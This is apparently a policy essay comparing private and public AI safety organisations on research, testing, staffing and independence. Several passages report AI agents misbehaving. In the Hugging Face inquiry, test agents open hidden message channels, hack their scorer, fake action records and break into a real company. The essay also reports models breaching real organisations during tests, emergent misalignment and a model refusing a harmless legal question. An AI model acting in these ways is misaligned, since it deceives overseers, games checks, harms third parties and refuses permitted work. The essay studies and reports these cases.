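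If the possible loss is large enough, though, almost any probability seems to justify spending. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a mugger who has no weapon but promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can raise the promised reward until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. An advocate of AI safety could similarly raise the possible loss by counting all the generations who might yet live. If extinction is a million times worse than a $100 trillion loss, the $1 billion programme breaks even at a *p* of one in a billion.

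A government could refuse to act on chances below some limit, but it would have to apply that limit to the whole danger, not to each source separately. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), the bottom of the range in the example. If 20 companies each had a 0.008% chance of causing the catastrophe, each would fall below Buffon's limit, but their combined chance would be about 0.16%, which is enough to justify the programme.

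If the loss is $100 trillion, the $1 billion programme is worth its cost only when *p* is at least 0.1%, so the case for it doesn't depend on tiny values of *p*. But its effect is small. At *p* = 0.1%, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Governments often pay for safety measures that reduce each person's risk by as little as that, but they can count the lives saved across millions of people. Extinction can happen only once, so officials would never find out whether this programme had prevented it.

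### Acting on a contested judgement

A donor who believes that *p* is 10% can pay for research without persuading anyone else. If she is wrong, she has wasted her own money. An official spends the money of people who may agree with LeCun, so the official owes them a reason for the spending that doesn't require them to accept the donor's estimate.

The same freedom is dangerous when a project might do harm. Suppose ten donors independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one funds it is about 65%. A public agency that required most of a panel to agree would fund harmful projects less often, but it would also reject more good projects that only one person understood.

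Officials don't need everyone to agree on the probability before they act. People who oppose a war or a health programme still pay taxes for it, and doing nothing about AI exposes worried citizens to a danger they didn't accept. Those citizens may even be the majority in the United States. In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds of respondents there saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). This public concern gives elected officials some authority to spend money on the danger, though it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

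For research on the scale of the example, officials may not have to choose between the experts. The superforecasters' 0.38% would make the programme worth about $3.8 billion, and even the sceptical group's 0.12% would make it worth $1.2 billion, a little more than its cost. These figures depend on the programme cutting *p* by 1%. If it cuts *p* by only 0.1%, it breaks even at *p* = 1%, so most of the researchers would still support it but most of the superforecasters wouldn't. An official who wants both groups' support should therefore put more effort into showing that the research works than into arguing about *p*. She couldn't avoid the dispute over *p* if she wanted the $1 trillion pause, which breaks even at 5%.

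## What private groups and public institutes have delivered

Nobody has measured how much any research programme lowers the chance of extinction, so a comparison of private groups with public institutes has to use smaller results, such as ideas that other researchers took up, tests of existing models and inquiries into failures. Private groups and companies have produced most of the ideas, and public institutes have become good at testing. Private researchers carried out the most revealing inquiry so far.

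### New ideas about alignment

MIRI's main contribution was to describe the alignment problem early. In a 2016 review, Open Philanthropy credited the institute with writing about it publicly and in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were working on it.

The alignment method that developers rely on most came from AI companies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's outputs and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to define with a scoring rule. The method later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. It stops working when people can't tell which of two outputs is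 better.

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the method at both companies, helped propose a remedy called debate while at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, who may find it easier to confirm a flaw that one system points out than to spot it alone. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, tested the idea at OpenAI by having people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers.

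Barnes fixed several weaknesses in the rules, then found one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that there was a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would ask why nobody could point to it. Irving said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that researchers still have no good solution.

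Owain Evans, who runs a small non-profit called Truthful AI, and his colleagues made one of the more surprising recent discoveries. They trained a model on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for instance by praising dictators. This didn't happen when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. Other organisations soon built on the result. Anthropic found a similar effect after training models on tasks where they could cheat, and AISI found one in open-weight models. OpenAI found that the effects of training on good behaviour can spread too.

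AISI's own researchers have also added to this work. Irving described a study in which David Africa of AISI found that training a model to behave consistently can make its written reasoning harder to follow. A separate paper found that much lighter training avoids this problem. These results are useful, but they refine ideas that began elsewhere, as one would expect of an institute founded in 2023.

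Researchers move between private groups and public institutes, so ideas are hard to credit to either. Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist. In 2026 he left to help found Resolution, a non-profit in Berkeley, and took several members of AISI's alignment team with him. The government had paid for a group that could do original alignment research, and much of that group now works for a private organisation.

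Resolution thinks the companies' safety research has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. It wants to pursue several theories at once. One goal is to prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough data and training time. Researchers have such proofs for some simple learning systems but not for neural networks, the kind of system behind today's models. Resolution hopes to find proofs for neural networks under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training closer to those assumptions. It doesn't expect to find proofs for real neural networks.

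Its founders admit that every one of these bets could fail. They are also trying to raise $100–150 million, so they have a reason to say the companies are neglecting something. But the complaint about missing theory is plausible. Irving says the companies now claim to want theoretical work but still aren't doing it, even though they can afford far larger teams than any non-profit.

### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI

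Theoretical work is also the hardest kind to judge. In 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to give MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, it asked for the institute's best recent results and received five. Four were about logical uncertainty, which is how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

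Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. It found only one outside reviewer for the paper on self-reasoning, because so few people had the right background. Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Dewey, two of his colleagues and the technical advisers then met for a day to discuss the work.

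Both the advisers and the outside reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers thought the papers together resembled what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which involves training large neural networks. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic of the four advisers. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it wasn't confident in its own verdict.

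MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the reviews of quality were little evidence of whether it had made progress. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made progress, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time either way. After reading that the reviewers were unimpressed, she should still think the chance is 50%.

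The judgement about relevance has held up better, since every leading model today is a deep learning system. But Open Philanthropy's opinion of the work soon changed. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of one of the five results. The outside reviewers hadn't seen that result in 2016 because MIRI hadn't finished writing it up.

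A specialist funder spent months reviewing one organisation, then raised its support sharply a year later. This is some evidence against the view that private grantmakers can recognise good alignment research when officials can't. Grantmakers and officials depend on the same few experts, and Christiano later became head of AI safety at the American public institute. But the funder's review was far more thorough than AISI's one-week sift of applications.

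### Measuring what models can do

Model testing is easier to judge, because another team can repeat a test. METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

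chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. If *h* is 60 minutes and *k* is 1, the model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released the two models nine months apart. METR corrected its estimates in March, reducing those for recent models by up to a fifth. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

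Longer tasks are expensive to add. Suppose METR wanted 20 tasks that each take a month of work (160 hours), and paid three people $100 an hour to attempt each one. That would cost $960,000 before any model had tried them. Public money could help, since everyone could use the results.

Irving's former DeepMind colleague Rohin Shah has argued that developers will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or a month, so the models won't learn to carry out years-long plans, such as plans to seize power. Irving thinks Shah confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A person can write a five-year plan in a week and then spend each following week on one piece of it, and a model might do the same.

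Whether this works depends on how well the model corrects its mistakes. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and the model has a 50% chance of completing each. If it gets one try at each step, it will almost certainly fail. If it can recognise a failure and try each step up to ten times, it has about a 95% chance of finishing. Some failures, such as getting caught, don't allow a second try, but a short time horizon still protects less than it appears to.

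The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for hacking skill, help with biological and chemical weapons, and several other dangers. It estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months. It got this figure by comparing the release dates of two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of older closed models that performed about as well.

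This helps a minister judge how long a dangerous skill will stay in a few companies' hands. It doesn't show how either kind of model would do in an attack on a particular bank or power station, where defenders may notice and respond. It also didn't depend much on government powers, because a private group could have downloaded the open models and tested them.

The AI Security Institute's access to models matters more before their release. AISI's *Careers* page promises recruits pre-release access to several frontier models, and the institute says its tests have led developers to make specific safety improvements. This is AISI's own account, but developers have let it keep testing their models. Developers also trust METR, a non-profit, with early access to some models.

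AISI's most widely shared product may be Inspect, its software for running evaluations. AISI published the code, and researchers around the world now use it. This fits the economic case for public institutes, though METR has also published tools and tasks.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 28 July METR published its ideas for investigating such incidents, and the next day OpenAI agreed to let two people from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examine the break-in. No government ordered this inquiry, the first by outsiders.

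*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, whose creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into by the permitted route. Many agents facing an impossible exercise looked for a way to cheat.

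The agents were mostly trying to fool the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face to learn how that program worked. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances because the results would help the other agents. Agents also learned to fake parts of their action records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of such faking. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached each answer, but it didn't, so much of this effort was unnecessary even for cheating.

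This is reward hacking on a much larger scale than the cleaning robot that tips over a bin. The evidence is good because the investigators could read the agents' written reasoning. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One investigator, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler search, some of which were also in the first set. To check how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the transcripts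 covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages.

The investigators could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If the average was 2 million, one person reading 300 tokens a minute in normal working hours would need about 70 years. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to do most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI.

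The agents reading the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. In one case they missed a large amount of data while making a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one failed to say that a plainly malicious act was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that their own agents had lied, but admit they might not have noticed.

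OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. A public investigator with legal powers could have gone further.

| Evidence | What the investigators had | What a public investigator could compel, if a law allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts | About 1,300, chosen by OpenAI's searches | Any that still exist, including those from before and after the chosen dates |
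| The main model | No access; OpenAI had locked it away from its own researchers too | Access for repeat experiments under secure conditions |
| How training produced the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope | Training records |
| OpenAI's staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Testimony from anybody with relevant knowledge |
| OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs | Outside the agreed scope | Security records and proof that the repairs work |

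The missing evidence matters because the inquiry gave a clearer account of what the agents did than of why they were willing to do it. The Decoder reports that METR wants a full investigation into whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR thinks the investigation could take weeks or months.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's work on plane crashes offers a model for such an investigation. The board can demand documents and question witnesses, and it publishes what it learns so that other airlines can avoid the same mistake. Neither AISI nor its American counterpart has similar powers over AI companies. However, the board often takes more than a year to finish an investigation, while the private team published its report 44 days after the attack ended. AI companies release new models every few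 months, so a slow report may describe systems that nobody uses any more.

Legal powers also wouldn't supply people who could understand the evidence. Even the private investigators thought a label that appeared throughout the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A public board would need investigators at least as skilled, and would probably have to hire them from the same small field.

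### Accidents during testing

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has lost control of tests. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The tests, run with a private contractor, were misconfigured, so models that were supposed to attack practice targets could reach real ones.

AISI also had an accident that month, when agents in its hacking tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet. It published an incident report, which Wijk and colleagues cite as another case of agents improvising message boards.

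These cases don't show whether public or private testers are more careful. A fair comparison would need the number of tests each ran, how dangerous the tests were, and how many accidents went unnoticed or unreported. An organisation that runs 1,000 tests and reports two accidents may be safer than one that runs 50 and reports none.

The three cases show that testing itself creates danger. To learn how well a model can hack, a tester may switch off the safeguards that would stop it, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. The test environment then has to contain the model without those safeguards. Biologists who study dangerous germs have their containment inspected before an experiment begins, and someone outside the testing team could do the same for AI tests. These inspections would matter as much at a public institute as at a company.

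### Staff, pay and turnover

Good testers are scarce, so the organisations' records depend on whom they can hire and keep. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 200 staff in mid-2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advertisement *Director AISI*. AISI calls this the world's largest government technical team for AI safety and security. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists responsible for other parts of the AI Act.

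Private groups have usually been much smaller. In 2016 MIRI estimated that $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers and some support staff. Resolution aims for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and says alignment has no large organisation focused on theory yet. AISI already has more technical staff than Resolution is aiming for, though they cover many subjects besides alignment.

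The advertisement for AISI's next director offered £100,000 to £162,500 a year, with a generous pension. Advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000 in total, including an allowance on top of the usual civil service salary. These are high salaries for the British government, but senior researchers at frontier developers can earn several times as much.

Some good researchers accept less money for work they think is more important. Josh Engels left DeepMind's safety team for METR in 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). AISI can attract such people too, and it also offers them influence over ministers. But a non-profit that offers similar freedom and better pay can hire them away.

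Public hiring can also be slow. Applying for a technical job at AISI is much like applying to a company, with a CV, a short statement, one or two skills tests and two to four interviews. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs, but some of the work also requires security vetting. The ordinary level of vetting usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just moved from California may therefore have to wait years before she can work on the most secret tests, which are one of the best reasons to have a public institute.

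The AI Security Institute (AISI) has changed leaders often. Its *AISI Team* page listed Oliver Ilott as director in March 2025. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, AISI advertised the job in June 2026, and by that November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were signing letters as its directors. Irving and Yarin Gal, two of the three research directors on the March 2025 page, have also left those roles.

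Some of this turnover did little harm. Ilott took a more senior government job in charge of emerging technology and AI, where his experience at AISI is still useful. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Leung, AISI's chief technology officer in 2025, became its vice-chair in September 2026 and also advises the government's AI taskforce. The loss of several alignment researchers to Resolution is more serious, because it is harder for a successor to take over a line of research than a manager's budget.

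The American centre has had a worse year, losing two directors. The second, Chris Fall, was a former Energy Department and White House official. When he resigned, the head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The centre was already testing companies' models for hacking and weapons skills, and testing agreements with companies are hard to manage when the director keeps changing.

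Private organisations lose people too. Bilal Chughtai resigned from DeepMind's safety team soon after Engels, saying the companies should slow down. DeepMind lost two safety researchers, but one of them joined METR, so the field lost less than DeepMind did.

### Why good tests say little about superintelligence

AISI and METR have shown that outside testers can learn a great deal about existing models, but this is not evidence that either is close to making a superintelligence safe.

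Part of the reason is statistical. If a model behaves well in 1,000 randomly chosen tests, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time in similar situations, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. More importantly, the calculation applies only to that model in situations like those tested. It doesn't cover a later model with untested abilities, or the same model given a real chance to seize power.

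Irving expects a sudden change in behaviour when models become more capable than people, because their training will then reward actions that people can no longer understand well enough to judge. He saw a small example at DeepMind around 2022. His team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did so fairly well. When they also taught it to write poetry, this good behaviour didn't carry over, and it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

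Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, suggested that this might be a weakness of older models, and that a much more capable one would surely apply a rule against racism to poems too. Irving agreed that better models may generalise better but didn't want to depend on it. He had recently asked one of Anthropic's newest models about his rental contract, and it refused to help because it misclassified the question as something like a cyberattack.

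A model can also understand a rule and still break it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face understood their instructions well enough to recognise that they were breaking them. Companies have tried hard to stop reward hacking, but it still appears in the models they sell. This failure is more informative than a passed test, because greater ability alone would not obviously stop a model from cheating and may make it better at hiding that it cheats.

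The companies plan to have AI systems help supervise their successors. Irving thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will. In one version of the plan, AI systems debate each other, but today's models lose accuracy after only a few exchanges. Researchers therefore can't yet observe what would happen if two superintelligent systems argued for hours. They can study the question with mathematics, or with small experiments designed to reproduce a particular problem, such as Barnes's hidden mistakes. A public institute can do both, but its access to new models, which makes it a good tester, isn't needed for either.

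The other difficulty is that time may be short. Irving thinks superintelligence might arrive in two or three years, though he says it could take ten. Resolution hopes to move faster by having AI systems do much of the research, but it accepts that this will work only if people can tell real progress from work that only looks like progress. The Hugging Face investigators faced a simpler version of this problem when their AI assistants wrote well over 1,000 pages about events that had already happened, and the investigators had to take much of it on trust.

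## How independent each kind of organisation is

OpenAI set the limits of the Hugging Face inquiry, chose the first transcripts and supplied the computing power. According to RBC-Ukraine, which cited a Reuters story, it also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis before publication, though the investigators said their main conclusions were unchanged. The investigators worked for non-profits but depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access. Other safety researchers answer to an employer, a grant agency or a minister, any of whom may dislike their findings.

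### Private non-profits

METR has unusually strict rules about money. According to its website, it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employee donations used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, was open to them as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. The change matters more now that Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity, because a group that depended on those shares would have more to spend whenever the company it examined became more valuable.

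METR's donors include several foundations, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AISI. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, roughly 70% of McAleese's estimate of what donors worldwide spent on existential risk from AI in all of 2024. METR could probably survive losing any one of these donors, which few small safety groups could do.

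METR can't buy access to unreleased models. Developers let it use their models free of charge, for tests and for its own research, and Barnes lists this among METR's conflicting incentives. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw this free access. People had begun to assume that METR officially oversaw the companies, so it explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had only piloted informal tests with them and had no formal commitments on access.

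Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment from the companies they evaluate. METR takes none for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their overseers, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as evaluators in older industries do. Payment gives an evaluator a reason to please the company, but an evaluator that refuses it can grow only as fast as donations allow, while the companies it examines grow much faster.

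Developers also have some control over what METR publishes. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. Readers can't check this, but having said it, METR could hide a serious redaction only by lying.

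METR has criticised a company that it depends on. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier finding that people answer such surveys inaccurately. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later.

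The labour market may influence evaluators less visibly than any contract does. A tester who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to go easy on the company, even if nobody there asks. Barnes wrote that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to hire. The pool of evaluators is also small. Ryan Greenblatt represented Redwood Research in the Hugging Face inquiry, and METR now lists him among its own technical staff.

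### Developers' safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years, mostly by building an AI system that could do alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

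OpenAI's July 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing the company had at the time. If OpenAI had 100 units then and ten times as much two years later, the pledge would still cover only 20 units, or 2% of the new total. OpenAI also said it would dedicate the computing over four years, which could mean 20 units a year or only 5. Nobody outside the company could check either figure.

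Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to its promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it reorganised to integrate the researchers more deeply with the rest of its research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the company had much more to do on safety, but neither statement explained where the computing power had gone.

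Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, was to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. METR had helped develop the idea behind such policies, and several other developers adopted versions of it.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and removed this commitment. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do research on the most advanced models. It also said that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had become dangerous enough to trigger the safeguards, that a single company couldn't meet the strictest security requirements alone, and that the political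 climate had turned against regulation. It promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals instead. (The assessment that METR criticised in May came from the first of these reports.)

Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but people could have made it in 2023, when the company accepted the commitment anyway. A company with a long lead can pause without falling behind, so a promise to pause only with such a lead gives little protection in a close race, when developers have most reason to cut corners. Anthropic at least changed its policy openly and explained why, whereas the public learned about OpenAI's computing from former employees and anonymous press sources.

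Companies can discourage such people from speaking. Until 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox exposed it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear could make other employees less willing to help evaluators, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

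OpenAI's non-profit parent has some formal power over safety and security decisions. When the company restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments that left these decisions under the non-profit's control, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth before safety. The court has not yet tested those claims. Because OpenAI made its commitments to attorneys general, someone outside the company can at least try to enforce them.

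### Companies founded to build safe superintelligence

Sutskever responded to his experience at OpenAI by founding another company, Safe Superintelligence Inc (SSI). It describes its aim as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and has no other product to distract it. SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch in June 2024 and later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use, then invested $5 billion, bringing the total raised to a reported $8 billion.

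SSI's competitors couldn't easily cut off its funding, and it raised billions despite OpenAI's opposition. In 2024, OpenAI asked its own investors not to fund five rivals, including SSI, according to *OpenAI tells investors to not invest in five AI startups* (2024), a Reuters report published by TimesLIVE.

Having a single product frees SSI's researchers from quarterly sales targets, but if they concluded that nobody could make a superintelligence safe, the company would have nothing to sell. Its investors would then want it to reconsider the conclusion or find another product. A non-profit or a university department could report the same result and still have work to do. SSI also plans to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, so it has the same conflict as every other developer, without the income that might let it wait.

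### Universities

A professor with a permanent post can publish an unwelcome result about Anthropic or the government without losing her salary. But grants usually pay for her students and computers, and in the United States many of those grants come from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Congress gave the NSF about $8.8 billion a year for 2025 and 2026. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that President Trump proposed $4.0 billion for 2027, a cut of about 55%. Congress can reject the proposal, but a professor considering admitting a student for five years has to allow for the possibility that it won't.

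Eric Yu, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Liu that his computer science department had limited recruitment to three graduate researchers because it lacked money. The limit began in 2024, so the 2027 proposal didn't cause it. He added that many professors with a Chinese background relied on the NSF because its terms were more neutral. They may find it harder to move to a funder with political aims.

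At the same time, the administration was offering $293 million for the Genesis Mission, which its director presents as part of a competition with China. A government can therefore steer academics without forbidding anything, by cutting the general funder's budget and paying for the subjects it prefers. The base funding that Toivanen recommends would protect academics better, as long as the government kept paying it.

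Universities also depend on developers for models. An academic group can study any model it can download, and nobody can take the copy away. To study the newest closed models, it needs either an ordinary customer account, which shows little of what happens inside the model, or the company's permission for deeper access. Its freedom to publish is therefore greatest for models that are some months behind the newest ones.

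### Public institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day they announced an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British AI industry, so one minister is responsible both for attracting AI companies and for examining their models.

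The new name did little visible harm to work on superintelligence. AISI launched the Alignment Project five months later, and in November 2026 it sent Burnham a letter that was mostly a warning about what companies were doing. But AISI's independence would face a harder test if its findings contradicted a decision its own minister had already made.

The American institute has changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its name and gave it new duties, including acting as industry's main contact in government, assessing foreign rivals' systems and resisting foreign rules that burdened American companies. Collin Burns was its director for only days in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that he lost the job after the White House discovered he had worked at Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the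 administration at the time.

People who understand frontier models have often worked for one of the few companies that build them. If the government disqualifies a company's former staff because of a quarrel with that company, it has fewer experts to choose from, and those who remain may worry about seeming too friendly to the company. Political pressure could therefore make government testers harsher on developers the government dislikes, as well as more lenient on those it favours.

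Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July. An official cited in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) said his appointment had always been interim. The same month, the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the White House didn't name the centre as a participant, although vulnerability testing is one of the centre's main jobs.

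In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently made an informal arrangement for the centre's managers to report to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that White House officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

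In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Clayton leads the new Super Intelligence Force, not the centre, and the force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its first stated task is to ensure that America keeps its lead. It must also study AI's risks, but Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Another of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, has to help AI companies win the race while also chairing the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating whether they have broken the law.

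Neither US CAISI nor UK AISI can require a company to give it access to a model. OpenAI describes its agreements with both as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. A company might hesitate to withdraw from such an agreement, since governments have other ways to hurt it. The Commerce Department, for example, blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But a minister who uses such powers to get access for testers also gains a reason to care what the tests find.

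### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same kind of "employee-like access" at OpenAI. But as late as 5 October both companies were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators published, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information and didn't seek approval over whole reports.

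The companies have reason to worry about leaks. Thieves stole a key to METR's account for using public models in 2026, and attackers later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. A new training method that may be worth billions to a competitor may also be the reason a model learned to deceive its testers.

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Six METR employees received offices, company computers and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators get less under the three tiers Anthropic plans, and those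 in the lowest tier need its permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators, whose work it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their terms with those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture |
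| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
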